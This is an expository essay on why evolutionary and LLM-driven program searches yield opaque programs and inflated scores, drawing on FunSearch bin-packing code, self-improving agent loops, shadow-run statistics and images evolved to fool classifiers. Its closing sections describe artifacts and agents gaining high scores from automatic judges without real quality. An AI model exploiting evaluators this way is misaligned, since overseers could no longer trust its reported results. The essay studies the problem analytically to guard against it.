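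Something similar happens when a language model writes the changes. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points at which a run had reached a new best score and, at each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but in the median case they recovered 76% of its score. Because they usually scored lower, they aren't equivalent to the original, but they suggest that the program someone eventually has to read is partly a result of random sampling.

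However, the number of equivalent programs does not determine how often a search finds them. In *Tierra's missing neutrality*, Standish expected neutral mutations, which don't affect a program's behaviour, to be especially common among Tierra's successful programs, because most other mutations are harmful. They were rarer than the number of available neutral mutations would predict, at least among offspring that went on to reproduce.

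Standish attributes this to competition between hosts and parasites. A parasite is shorter than its host and copies itself faster, so parasites multiply until hosts run short. A new parasite that behaves exactly like the old ones has no advantage over them and may have no free host nearby. Standish found the same effect among parasites in a separate model based on RNA folding. In open-ended systems where artifacts compete, redundancy may therefore build up more slowly than the count alone suggests.

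### Useless code and reused parts

In genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutating and recombining them, programs often keep growing after their scores have stopped improving. Researchers call this bloat. Much of the extra material consists of introns, which are pieces of code that have no effect on the result. (The word comes from biology, where an intron is a stretch of a gene that the cell cuts out before making a protein.)

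The ten-slot program suggests one explanation. Adding an eleventh slot raises the number of equivalent programs from 3,281,250 to 25,781,250. If a search lets length vary and treats programs with equal scores alike, it will tend to drift towards longer programs because there are more of them. Padding may also protect the working code. A random change hits one of the four working instructions 40% of the time in a ten-slot program but only 10% of the time in a 40-slot program, so the longer program's offspring are more likely to keep their parent's score. *EvoSpeak* (2025) cites a review of theories of bloat and a comparison of ways to control it.

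Programs evolved by language models often grow too. In 59 runs on mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues found that the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In 62 runs on programming-contest problems, which started from much larger programs, the length and the number of constants changed little. *InferenceEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that evolves programs for estimating cause and effect from data, reports that the evolved programs were longer than the baselines on all four benchmarks.

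The extra code in a longer program may be useful rather than bloat. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) compared the complexity of evolved programs with their performance on three tasks. More complex programs tended to do better at general numerical optimization and at packing items into bins. Simpler programs did better at finding short routes between cities, even though the code for that task grew more complex as the search continued.

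Someone has to read code line by line to show that it is useless. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) did this for programs from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve. The programs had to put items into bins as they arrived, using as few bins as possible. For each item, a program gave every bin a priority, and the item went into the bin with the highest priority.

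The most readable program, c12, handled items of size 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. It uses a list of 11 cases to give each bin a priority based on how much space the item would leave, and the item goes in the bin with the highest priority. If the item would leave 7 units or less, the priority is at least 1 and rises as the fit gets tighter. If it would leave more than 21, the priority is 0.99. The six cases in between give priorities from 0.9 to 0.98. The program never chooses a bin that falls under these six cases, because an empty bin is always available and has priority 0.99, since any item would leave at least 50 units in it. Five of the six cases can be deleted without changing where any item goes. The sixth has to stay, because it then covers the whole range and keeps those bins below 0.99.

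Once Herrmann and Pallez had removed this, c12 was understandable. No item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with less than 20 units left can't hold another. The program fills a bin to that point only when very little space would be wasted, and otherwise leaves enough room for another item.

Constants are harder to explain than useless lines. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let an automatic tuner adjust their constants, with only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score from the whole run. Much of the search's late progress in these runs was therefore only tuning, and there may be no reason for a particular constant except that it scored well.

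About 30% of the lines that the language models added to programs were exact copies of lines deleted earlier from the same lineage, typically five iterations before. A line's presence in the final program is therefore weak evidence that it solved a problem when it was added.

Old parts can also acquire new functions, which biologists call exaptation. Ecoffet and colleagues list it among the reasons open-ended searches are hard to predict. They describe human reason in similar terms, as something that evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, and that people now use to question the desires evolution gave them. In Thompson's tone circuit, an oscillation that had been the output became an internal signal. A part's earlier function partly shaped its form, so studying its present function will not fully explain it.

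### Parts that only work together

Engineers divide a machine into parts with separate functions and agree on what passes between them. Someone designing a radio can rely on the power supply to deliver a steady voltage without knowing how it does so. This arrangement takes extra effort and rules out some shortcuts, but it makes the machine easier to test and repair.

A score for the behaviour of the whole machine does not reward any of this. If a change to one part exploits a quirk in another, the score rises and the change stays. The quirk can also be in the substrate, the medium in which the artifact runs. The tone circuit, for example, relied on cells that had no wired path to its output. After enough of these changes, there may be no separate functions for an analyst to find.

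This can happen even in four lines of code. Another FunSearch program, c14, packs items into bins of capacity 100. It first gives each bin the score

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2}\left(1+\frac{1}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the size of the item, $b$ is the space left in the bin and $c$ is the maximum capacity. The next line makes the score negative for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. If the program stopped there, it would put an item into a bin that it fills exactly or, if there was none, open a new bin, which would be extremely wasteful.

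The last line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, so whether a bin gets the item depends partly on which bin precedes it. Herrmann and Pallez think reading the code is no longer enough at this point, and they needed several sets of experiments to find out what the program did. Every line is simple arithmetic, but the first part would be a bad packing rule on its own, and the subtraction makes no sense without it.

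Evolved systems sometimes have separate parts. In *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018) simulated evolution with mutations that favoured simple patterns, rather than the uniformly random mutations most models use. They found that modular structure could evolve and that later generations preserved structures from earlier ones. How a search varies its candidates may therefore matter as much as how it scores them.

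### The effect of rewarding novelty

Some searches reward difference for its own sake. Novelty search, for example, scores a candidate by how far its behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the archive. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also requires new artifacts to keep surprising the observer. People are familiar with a limited number of designs, so a system that keeps producing new ones must eventually produce designs that nobody has a name for or experience with.

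However, a solution can differ from everything in the search's archive and still be familiar to people. A search that starts from nothing could rediscover a well-known method and score it as fully novel. Language models also bias the search towards code people can follow, because they learned to program from code that was mostly written for people to read.

The evidence for this cause is weaker than for redundancy. Van Stein and colleagues described each evolved program by 26 features of its code and mapped the programs so that similar ones lay close together. Separate evolutionary runs mostly occupied separate regions, while runs that sampled programs without building on earlier ones overlapped somewhat. This suggests that lineages drift apart even without a reward for novelty. But the mapping method can exaggerate gaps between groups, and the study did not test whether people found the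 later programs harder to follow.

### Computations without a shortcut

Wolfram offers a more radical explanation, which applies even to programs with no useless code. He argues that the behaviour of many programs cannot be predicted much faster than by running them step by step, a property he calls computational irreducibility. If he is right, some artifacts have no short description from which a person could work out their behaviour.

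The cellular automata show what this might look like. One three-colour rule produces a pattern that alternates between regular and apparently random stretches, then dies out after 10,863 steps. Nothing obvious in the earlier rows indicates that it will end. Another rule's pattern looks disordered until step 7,129, when it starts repeating every six steps. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary pattern of this kind will ever die out.

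Wolfram also argues that long-lived patterns have to be complicated. In a family of about two billion two-colour rules, about 75 million produce patterns that eventually die out, and the longest-lived lasts 308 steps. Because the search covered every rule, he could be sure that the family contains no simpler way to last that long. He therefore attributes the complexity to "computational necessity" rather than the accidents of evolution.

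But whether a solution has to be hard to follow depends on the family of rules being searched. With 309 colours, a single cell could count down one colour at a time until it went blank after 308 steps, and anyone could follow the rule. Wolfram acknowledges that a problem may have a "simple engineering solution" that adaptive evolution does not find. In that case, evolution must miss such solutions because they are rare or hard to reach, which is much closer to the argument from counting programs.

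The general claim also rests on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any process that is not obviously simple is as sophisticated as any other, including any method someone might use to predict it. The principle is a broad hypothesis, and Wolfram does not prove irreducibility for the individual evolved rules.

Wolfram's observations suggest that people can partly understand evolved rules. These rules often show more "apparent mechanism" than rules picked at random, such as sturdy geometric shapes that keep a pattern alive. Identifying such a shape gives a partial shortcut to working out what the rule does. Wolfram does not know how much the complexity of evolved rules differs in general from that of random ones.

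For most engineering purposes, people can also run the program. Irreducibility is a serious obstacle to predicting what a program will do over a period much longer than any test, but it is less of an obstacle to finding which line caused a past failure.

### What the undecidability proof covers

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* proves a related result. The proof measures the information needed to specify $x$ by $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $x$. The paper counts an evolving system's state at time $t$, written $M_t$, as adapted to an environment $E$ if a program of at most $\epsilon$ bits can reconstruct $E$ from $M_t$, or $K(E\mid M_t)\le\epsilon$.

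Suppose an algorithm $D$ could determine whether the system had adapted for good by any given time. Someone could run it for time 1, then time 2, and so on until it first gave the answer yes, at time $\delta$. The algorithm, the system's rules $S$, the environment and the starting state $M_0$ would together be enough to specify $\delta$, which means that

$$K(\delta)\le K(D)+K(S)+K(E)+K(M_0)+O(1).$$

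The $O(1)$ is a fixed allowance for the program that does the searching. If specifying $\delta$ takes more information than the right-hand side contains, then $D$ cannot exist. The paper shows that such systems exist by building them around the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a program will ever stop.

The main theorem extends this argument to a system that keeps adapting as its environment changes, at times $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$. If an algorithm could list these times, the complexity of infinitely many adapted states could grow only about as fast as $\log\log i$. With logarithms to base 2, $\log\log i$ is only about 8 when $i$ is $10^{100}$. Strong open-endedness, as the paper defines it, requires complexity to grow without repeatedly falling back to such low levels. (The paper's complexity measures treat random strings as simple, so a system cannot qualify by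 producing noise.) The adaptation times of a strongly open-ended system are therefore uncomputable, and any algorithm can find only finitely many of them.

The theorem does not apply directly to real systems. It assumes infinitely many possible states, but a computer has finite memory, so any deterministic program on a closed computer must eventually stop or repeat itself. No finite run can show that a system is strongly open-ended, and the paper's example of such a system cannot run on any computer because it would have to solve the halting problem.

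*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* explores the idea by simulating networks of 100 on-off switches for a million steps. It measures how much time a network spends in different repeating cycles, and calls this measure a finite-time proxy. Several ways of making the switches less predictable raised the measure, but they did so by adding randomness, so the experiment does not test undecidability itself.

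Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem limits forecasts of when adapted states will appear and how they will behave. It does not imply that a finished artifact is hard to explain. It therefore does little to show why c14 was so difficult to read, since Herrmann and Pallez had the whole program and could run it as often as they liked.

### The case for simple outcomes

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that evolution has a strong bias towards simple outcomes, even when simplicity brings no advantage. Such a bias in random variation would help explain why so many living things are symmetrical.

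A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with $M$ keys has a $1/M^{1000}$ chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey can produce the string 010101… by typing a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times. The chance of that is $1/M^{21}$, which is vastly greater. A string with no pattern has no such short program. Genes are more like the program than the string, because an organism grows by following them.

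For a broad class of systems, earlier work had derived an upper limit on the probability $P(p)$ that a random genotype produces the outcome $p$:

$$P(p)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(p)-b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(p)$ is an estimate of the outcome's complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the system. Each additional unit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor. The result holds only if there are far more genotypes than outcomes and the rules connecting them stay simple as the system grows.

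The ten-slot program shows the same bias. A behaviour that needs four working instructions can be produced by 3,281,250 programs, while one that needs eight can be produced by only $\binom{10}{8}\times 5^2 = 1{,}125$. Random variation is therefore about 2,900 times as likely to produce a program for the simpler behaviour, so the redundancy that makes programs untidy also makes simple behaviours common.

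Johnston and colleagues tested the idea with polyominoes, shapes made of square tiles that stick together at matching edges. A genotype specified the edges, and the simulation gave the same top score to every shape with exactly 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes. Only 17 belong to the two most symmetric classes, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the evolving populations. That is more than 200,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Sampling genotypes at random, with no selection, predicted which shapes would be common.

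The same pattern appears in nature. Among 34,287 protein complexes, the common arrangements were mostly simple and symmetric. RNA molecules of 30 units can fold into about three million structures, but a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603, and the simpler ones were much more frequent. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a similar bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures used as a simple model of how bodies develop.

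This is strong evidence against the idea that evolution naturally produces complicated outcomes. However, Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes, and to matter most over long periods, when evolution depends on new variation. The bias may also apply only loosely to programs written by language models, which do not sample at random from all possible programs.

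A demanding task can also rule out simple outcomes altogether. In Wolfram's automata, the patterns that lasted longest generally needed nearly every entry in the rule. A bias towards simplicity can then favour only the less complicated of the remaining patterns.

### Whether a simple outcome has a readable mechanism

Johnston and colleagues measured the simplicity of outcomes, such as a finished shape. To diagnose an artifact, a person needs to understand the mechanism behind the outcome, and that mechanism can be far more complicated. All 3,281,250 versions of the four-instruction program behave in the same simple way, but most of them are convoluted. Thompson's tone circuit also had about as simple an output as possible, but its mechanism was hard to follow.

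In one example, Johnston and colleagues studied a model of the yeast cell cycle with 60 linked equations and 156 parameters. When they varied the parameters at random, simple curves for the concentration of one important protein complex were much more common than complicated ones, and the curve that occurs in real yeast was the simplest they found. Explaining even this simple curve would still mean working through the 60 equations.

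Sometimes the mechanism is simple as well. For the polyominoes, Johnston and colleagues removed the redundant instructions from each genotype and looked for the shortest set that built a given shape. This set was often the most common one. They also suggest that simple parts can more easily take on new functions without losing their old ones, which might help evolution build modular systems. In cases like these, pruning should leave something a person can read, as it did with c12.

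The bin-packing programs did not have to be opaque. Herrmann and Pallez had to work out for themselves how the evolved programs worked, and they used that analysis to design a rule with just two parameters. The rule puts an item into the fullest bin where it would leave very little space. If there is no such bin, the item goes into the first one where it would leave plenty. This rule is simpler than the evolved programs, packs more efficiently and works on a wider range of problems.

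*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. A language model wrote programs to solve puzzles about coloured grids, using either a restricted set of operations that people can check more easily or any Python code. With evolutionary search, the restricted programs solved 58.4 puzzles on average and the unrestricted ones 60.3, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. After a correction for software crashes, the difference was 3.0 puzzles, somewhat more than that variation. When the model only sampled programs, without evolving them, unrestricted code solved between 1.7 and 12.2 more puzzles in all 15 comparisons.

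## How can chance pass for discovery?

When a search tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is usually too high, because a candidate can come first through luck as well as quality. For example, a tone circuit came first in Thompson's first generation because of measurement noise. Anyone who tries to explain such a result may be looking for a mechanism that does not exist. Chance can also make a system look creative when no selection is taking place.

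Most of the evidence here comes from unconstrained searches with a fixed goal. The exceptions are simulated ecologies, where nobody sets a goal and species persist or die out.

### The best of a thousand noisy scores

Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each is tested once, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}\approx 1.12$. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.6 above average. But only a fifth of the variance in scores (0.25 out of 1.25) comes from differences in quality, so the winner's expected true advantage is only a fifth of its lead, or about 0.7.

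The general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid \bar y]=\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2/n}\,(\bar y-\mu),$$

where $q$ is a candidate's true quality, $\bar y$ is its average score over $n$ tests, $\mu$ is the average quality of all candidates, $s$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one test. The fraction is called the shrinkage factor. With 25 tests per candidate it rises from 0.2 to 0.86. The winner's score is then only about 1.7 above average, but its expected true advantage is about 1.5, close to the 1.6 that perfect measurement would give.

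That takes 25,000 tests. If the budget is only 1,000 tests, testing 100 candidates ten times each gives an expected true advantage of about 1.1, which is more than testing 1,000 candidates once each would give.

The formula assumes that quality and noise are normally distributed and independent of each other, and that the noise is independent across candidates. The repeated tests must also be independent. Running a deterministic program 25 times on the same inputs gives the same number each time and does not remove any bias in the inputs.

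Real searches often break these assumptions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the case where candidates share an error because they all face the same test questions. The shared error does not change which candidate comes first, but it makes them all look better or worse compared with the version they might replace. Hu and Tang also found that occasional disastrous candidates skewed the distribution of quality, which led the normal formula to overstate how reliable the scores were.

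Many searches keep any change that scores better than the current version. A change that makes a program worse by one standard deviation of the noise in its score will still pass about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will look on average like an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

### Archives that keep lucky entries

A lucky score does more damage when the search stores the artifact and builds on it. The winner in the example has a recorded score of 3.6 and an expected true advantage of 0.7. Suppose a later candidate is truly 1.5 above average, as fewer than one in 700 are. If a single test decides between them, the later candidate has only about a 2% chance of beating the recorded score. Meanwhile, the search keeps producing offspring from the lucky entry, and they inherit its design without the chance error that raised its score.

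*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) studies this problem in quality-diversity search, which looks for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps its archive as a grid. Each cell stands for a type of behaviour, such as how much a walking robot uses each leg, and holds the best-scoring solution of that type. The algorithm picks parents from the grid at random, changes them slightly and tests each offspring once. An offspring enters the grid if its cell is empty or it outscores the occupant.

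Noise affects both the score and the behaviour measurement, so a solution may look better than it is or be placed in the wrong cell. Erratic solutions have an advantage because their varying behaviour lets them occupy several cells.

To find out how good a finished archive was, Flageat and Cully re-tested every solution 512 times, took the median results and filed the solutions in a new grid. They did this for four simulated robot tasks. On one, a walking task, the MAP-Elites archive turned out worse than an archive of randomly generated solutions. Flageat and Cully attribute such results to MAP-Elites repeatedly testing similar solutions until one gets a lucky result.

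The obvious remedy, testing each new solution several times before admitting it, worked surprisingly badly. With the smallest testing budget, it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suggest that repeated testing stifled exploration. Early controllers that can walk only some of the time do badly on repeated tests, but they may be the ancestors of controllers that walk reliably.

Admitting new solutions easily and reconsidering them later worked better. Archive-sampling empties the grid every generation, tests each solution once more and puts it back according to its running average. It keeps a few spare solutions in each cell in case the main one moves. Deep-Grid stores several solutions in each cell and lets a new one replace any of them, so a single high score cannot protect a solution for long. Deep-Grid did best on three of the four tasks. On the hardest, a 3D robot whose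 controller reacts to the robot's state, Archive-sampling and a variant of it did much better, provided that the budget was large enough to re-test the whole archive.

### Gains that shrink on re-testing

Self-improving language-model agents run a similar loop on their own instructions. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four versions, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a fixed set of test items. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of the proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting.

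In a pre-registered study with 16 test items, the final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items the excess was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a published tool for evolving prompts. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 18.8 points at sorting banking queries, but the real gain was 1.2 points. At classifying questions it showed 38.8 points and really gained 19.2, so a badly overstated gain can still be a large one. (GEPA's published results use separate test sets and do not have this bias.)

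Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found essentially no real gain in a harder setting. They re-tested every piece of written advice that agents evolved in 16 runs for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The scores recorded during the runs rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-testing the average change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points. When the researchers compared two pieces of advice by running each once, the one with the higher score was the better one 49.7% of the time.

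Some pieces of advice were better than others. For each task, the best of 100 had an estimated success rate of 61.8%, against 49.2% for a typical one. But even if all 100 had been equally good, the one with the highest estimate would have looked better than average by chance. Zeng and colleagues calculated that this effect explained all but about three points of the difference.

Evolution may be more likely than random sampling to select a lucky score, because it keeps returning to whatever has scored well. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used both methods to look for rewards that would help an agent learn small grid-world puzzles. Each search tried 120 rewards with three random seeds per task, and Metoyer re-tested the top three from each with ten fresh seeds. All three evolved rewards scored lower in the re-test, and the leader fell from 0.707 to 0.587 on a scale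 from 0 to 1. All three randomly sampled rewards scored higher, and the best reached 0.632.

Metoyer noticed this pattern after the fact and treats the explanation as exploratory. Selection on luck cannot fully explain the pattern, because it should also have inflated the scores of the random finalists, which were the top three of 120 as well. The evolved reward that Metoyer finally chose also outperformed its random counterpart on a task that neither search had used.

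An automated researcher usually judges an idea by the program it wrote to test it, so the idea can get too much credit when the program is good. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write several programs for each idea on a range of data-classification tasks. They picked the idea with the best average score, kept its best program and scored that program on separate data. Under two workflows, the selected programs improved accuracy by 0.48 and 0.80 points, while newly written programs for the same ideas improved it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of this difference, and the median task showed almost none. Still, a reader of the experiment's log could easily credit an idea with a gain that came from details of one program.

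Selecting the best of several results is quite safe when the noise is small. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents hundreds of times on the same task, improving a program that predicts late flights. They scored each result on a million flights the agent had never seen. The noise in this score was about a twentieth of the spread between runs, so the shrinkage factor was close to 1. Keeping the best of three acceptable results reliably gave a better program.

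Yet on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code. The original scores were accurate, but much of what they measured was specific to the first year's flights. Testing on those same flights with any number of new seeds would not have revealed this.

Agents that automate AI alignment research have had mixed results with this kind of transfer. Anthropic had nine copies of its Claude model look for ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's labels. On a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels, their best method scored 0.97, while two human researchers had reached 0.23. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the method scored 0.94 on a new set of mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on coding. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the result did not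 carry over to one of Anthropic's production models, which was far larger than the models used in the search. In later work on ten alignment failures, Anthropic found that the best automated methods did carry over to an unseen benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Gains from automated research are therefore sometimes quite general, but researchers cannot establish that from the score used to select the methods.

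Luck also affects which search method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the strategy that looked worst on one optimization task with one seed was the best with forty seeds. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 published comparisons in which a new method led its closest rival by a median of 3.4 points. None reported how much the result varied between runs. On Terminal-Bench, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 23 runs of each method.

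Few researchers seem to guard against mistaking chance for discovery. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found that 17 of about 90 papers on self-improvement allowed for noise when deciding which changes to keep, though the people classifying the papers agreed on this item little better than chance.

Re-testing results with fresh seeds or unused data is a basic precaution that takes little compute. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. It later re-runs the leading candidates with fresh seeds and reports the new average instead of the original best score. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each run on 64 unused items, which took a tenth as much compute as the search. This removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still typically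 off by about six points.

Correcting the report does not necessarily improve the search. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting changes, and none reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher. They suspect that a lucky current version already makes acceptance strict, because later candidates must beat its inflated score. Zeng and colleagues did not test searches like AlphaEvolve that score programs deterministically, where the problem may be smaller. Deterministic scoring avoids noise between runs, but the search can still favour programs that happen to suit its particular test cases.

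### Novelty and complexity without selection

Many open-ended systems have no score to re-test. People judge them by whether they keep producing new or more complex things, and chance alone can produce both.

A computer could start with a string of 100 binary digits and repeatedly copy the latest version, flipping one digit at random each time. There are about $10^{30}$ possible strings, and roughly 99 of every 100 copies would be new. No experiment could run long enough to exhaust the new strings, but no copy would be better than any other.

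Complexity can grow in much the same way. Suppose a program starts with one instruction, and each new copy gains or loses one with equal probability. The program can't have fewer than one instruction, so it tends to get longer. After 10,000 copies its expected length is about 80 instructions, even though length has no effect on which copies survive. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* cites recent arguments that increases in complexity in nature are often nonadaptive too.

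Neutral drift of this kind can dominate even when a search is nominally selecting for something. Zeng and colleagues started several runs of each method from the same artifact. By the last round, the true quality of the results had a standard deviation across runs of roughly two to five points. They compare this to an unguided random walk. The log of such a run would still contain a series of accepted improvements, and a reader could easily invent a reason for each.

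### Comparing a system with its shadow

Bedau, Snyder and Packard proposed a way to estimate how much of a system's apparent success is due to chance. They compare the system with a shadow run, a copy that is as similar as possible but has selection switched off. If a species does no better in the real system than species typically do in the shadow run, its success is not evidence of adaptation.

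In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish applied the method to Ecolab, a simulated ecology in which species grow, compete and mutate. Whenever the real populations change, the program assigns the same changes to the shadow populations in random order. Some real species gain consistently because they are well adapted, but in the shadow those gains go to species at random, so in the long run every shadow species behaves like an average one.

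Three measures, known as evolutionary activity statistics, use this comparison. Diversity is the number of species. Cumulative activity is the amount by which a species' population exceeds its shadow's, summed over the species' lifetime and averaged over all species. New activity is the number of species whose activity has just crossed a threshold, divided by diversity.

The threshold determines which new species count as successes. Other Ecolab studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. The shadow run showed that activity between 10 and 50 was nearly as common without selection as with it, so the threshold was raised to 50. Many species that would have counted as successful innovations under the old threshold were probably just lucky. Standish considers adaptation highly likely above 50.

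Bedau used the three measures to classify evolving systems. In the most creative class, diversity grows without limit while new adaptive species keep appearing. Standish reports that the fossil record since the rise of multicellular life falls clearly into this class, but none of the artificial systems Bedau had tested, including Tierra, did. When Standish set the mutation rate in Ecolab very high, new species appeared constantly but none lasted long enough to build up activity. Judged only by the number of new species, this setting would have looked the most inventive.

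Language-model researchers have begun to use a similar control, an untrained or unchanged copy of the model. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent's results still shifted by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 percentage points in three repetitions with its self-improvement switched off.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows why comparing a model once before and once after training is not enough. Some researchers say that training has expanded a model's abilities if the model could not solve a problem in, say, 128 attempts before training but solves it at least once afterwards. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice. On the second test it solved seven of the 25 competition problems it had failed on the first, which would count as seven new abilities. It solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts, so requiring two successes would have excluded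 them all. But across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still counted as new abilities under this stricter rule. The rate came close to zero only when the researchers required five successes.

A shadow run also depends on what the researcher decides to count. Misra (2009), in *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems*, gives the example of a simulated chemistry of binary strings. An observer who treats every string as a separate entity counts six, while one who groups strings by their first three digits counts three. Misra warns that such arbitrary choices can make evolution appear where there is none. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution* raises the same objection to activity statistics and adds that they treat a component as the same thing even if its function changes.

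The MODES toolbox, a later set of measures, tracks change, novelty, complexity and ecological potential. It first filters out lineages that leave no descendants after a chosen period, so a burst of short-lived mutants does not count as innovation. It can also measure complexity by disabling parts of an organism's genome and counting only the parts whose loss reduces fitness, which excludes useless padding. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution* notes that some of the measures make sense only in Avida, a particular system of self-copying programs.

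The filter for short-lived lineages cannot remove drift entirely. In a population of fixed size, some lineages die out by chance, and eventually all the survivors descend from a single ancestor even if every organism is equally fit. That lineage passes the filter because some lineage had to survive. A shadow run would reveal this, since one lineage would take over there too.

### What a persistent feature does not prove

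If a feature persists much longer than its counterpart in the shadow run, selection probably helped it persist, but selection may not have favoured the feature itself. A useless piece of code can spread because it sits in the same program as a useful one. Switching off selection removes the advantage of both, so comparison with the shadow run cannot reveal which one was useful. To find out, the researcher has to disable the code and see whether the program gets worse.

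Even this shows only that the code contributes to the score, which may not measure what the researcher thinks. In Layzell's experiment on evolved oscillators, some circuits scored well by picking up radio waves. Disconnecting the part that acted as a receiver would presumably have lowered the score and made it look like a working part of an oscillator. To tell an oscillator from a receiver, the researcher needs a test in which the two would behave differently, such as moving the circuit away from nearby computers.

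The success of Metoyer's evolved reward depended heavily on a condition that stayed fixed throughout the search. The reward held up when re-tested with fresh seeds and worked on an unfamiliar task. Metoyer then changed the fixed condition by giving the agent a free action that reset its internal needs and so earned it an immediate reward. On one of the original tasks, the agent's average success during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with no added reward. Metoyer was looking for this kind of weakness. Re-testing with fresh seeds alone would not have revealed it, just as it cannot expose an artifact that reliably fools its evaluator.

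## How can meaningless artifacts satisfy an automatic judge?

An automatic judge measures something that usually accompanies the quality people want, such as a classifier's confidence that a picture shows a starfish. A search may find artifacts that score highly without having that quality. These artifacts keep scoring highly when re-tested, whereas one that scored highly by chance tends to score lower.

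The score from a single test is

$$y=q+b+e,$$

where $q$ is the artifact's true quality, $b$ is the evaluator's fixed error about that artifact, and $e$ is chance error. Averaging many tests shrinks $e$ but does nothing to $b$. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, suppose that the error is fixed for each candidate instead of changing from test to test. The winner's expected true advantage is still only 0.7, and testing every candidate 25 times would no longer raise it. Offspring also usually inherit whatever misled the evaluator, so the search can build on it.

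The fooling images and fast programs described below came from unconstrained searches with a fixed goal. A recent imitation of Picbreeder is closer to an open-ended system because no overall score guided it. The communication experiments trained pairs of agents on fixed games and kept no archive, but they show how easily people can misread a high score.

### Images that only a classifier recognises

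Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images for AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each type, and treated each class as a type. An image's score was the network's confidence that it belonged to the class. The researchers had hoped to get recognisable pictures.

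In one version, the search changed individual pixels. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only about 22%, but for 45 classes the search had found static-like images that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. In the other version, small networks like those in Picbreeder generated the images. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, yet people who did not know the intended class would not have recognised most of the images. A network trained on handwritten digits was even easier to fool. Within 50 generations, every run had produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence.

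The images had some features of the objects the network labeled them as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network seemed to respond to typical details whether or not they formed a whole object.

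Nguyen and colleagues suggest that meaningless images can satisfy a classifier because it learns only $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$. It has to divide all possible images among its classes, including vast numbers that look nothing like a photograph. An image can therefore be far from every real starfish and still be deep inside the region the network assigns to starfish. A model that also estimated $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, could lower its confidence when $p(x)$ is low. The researchers could not test this because such models did not work well on large photographs at the time.

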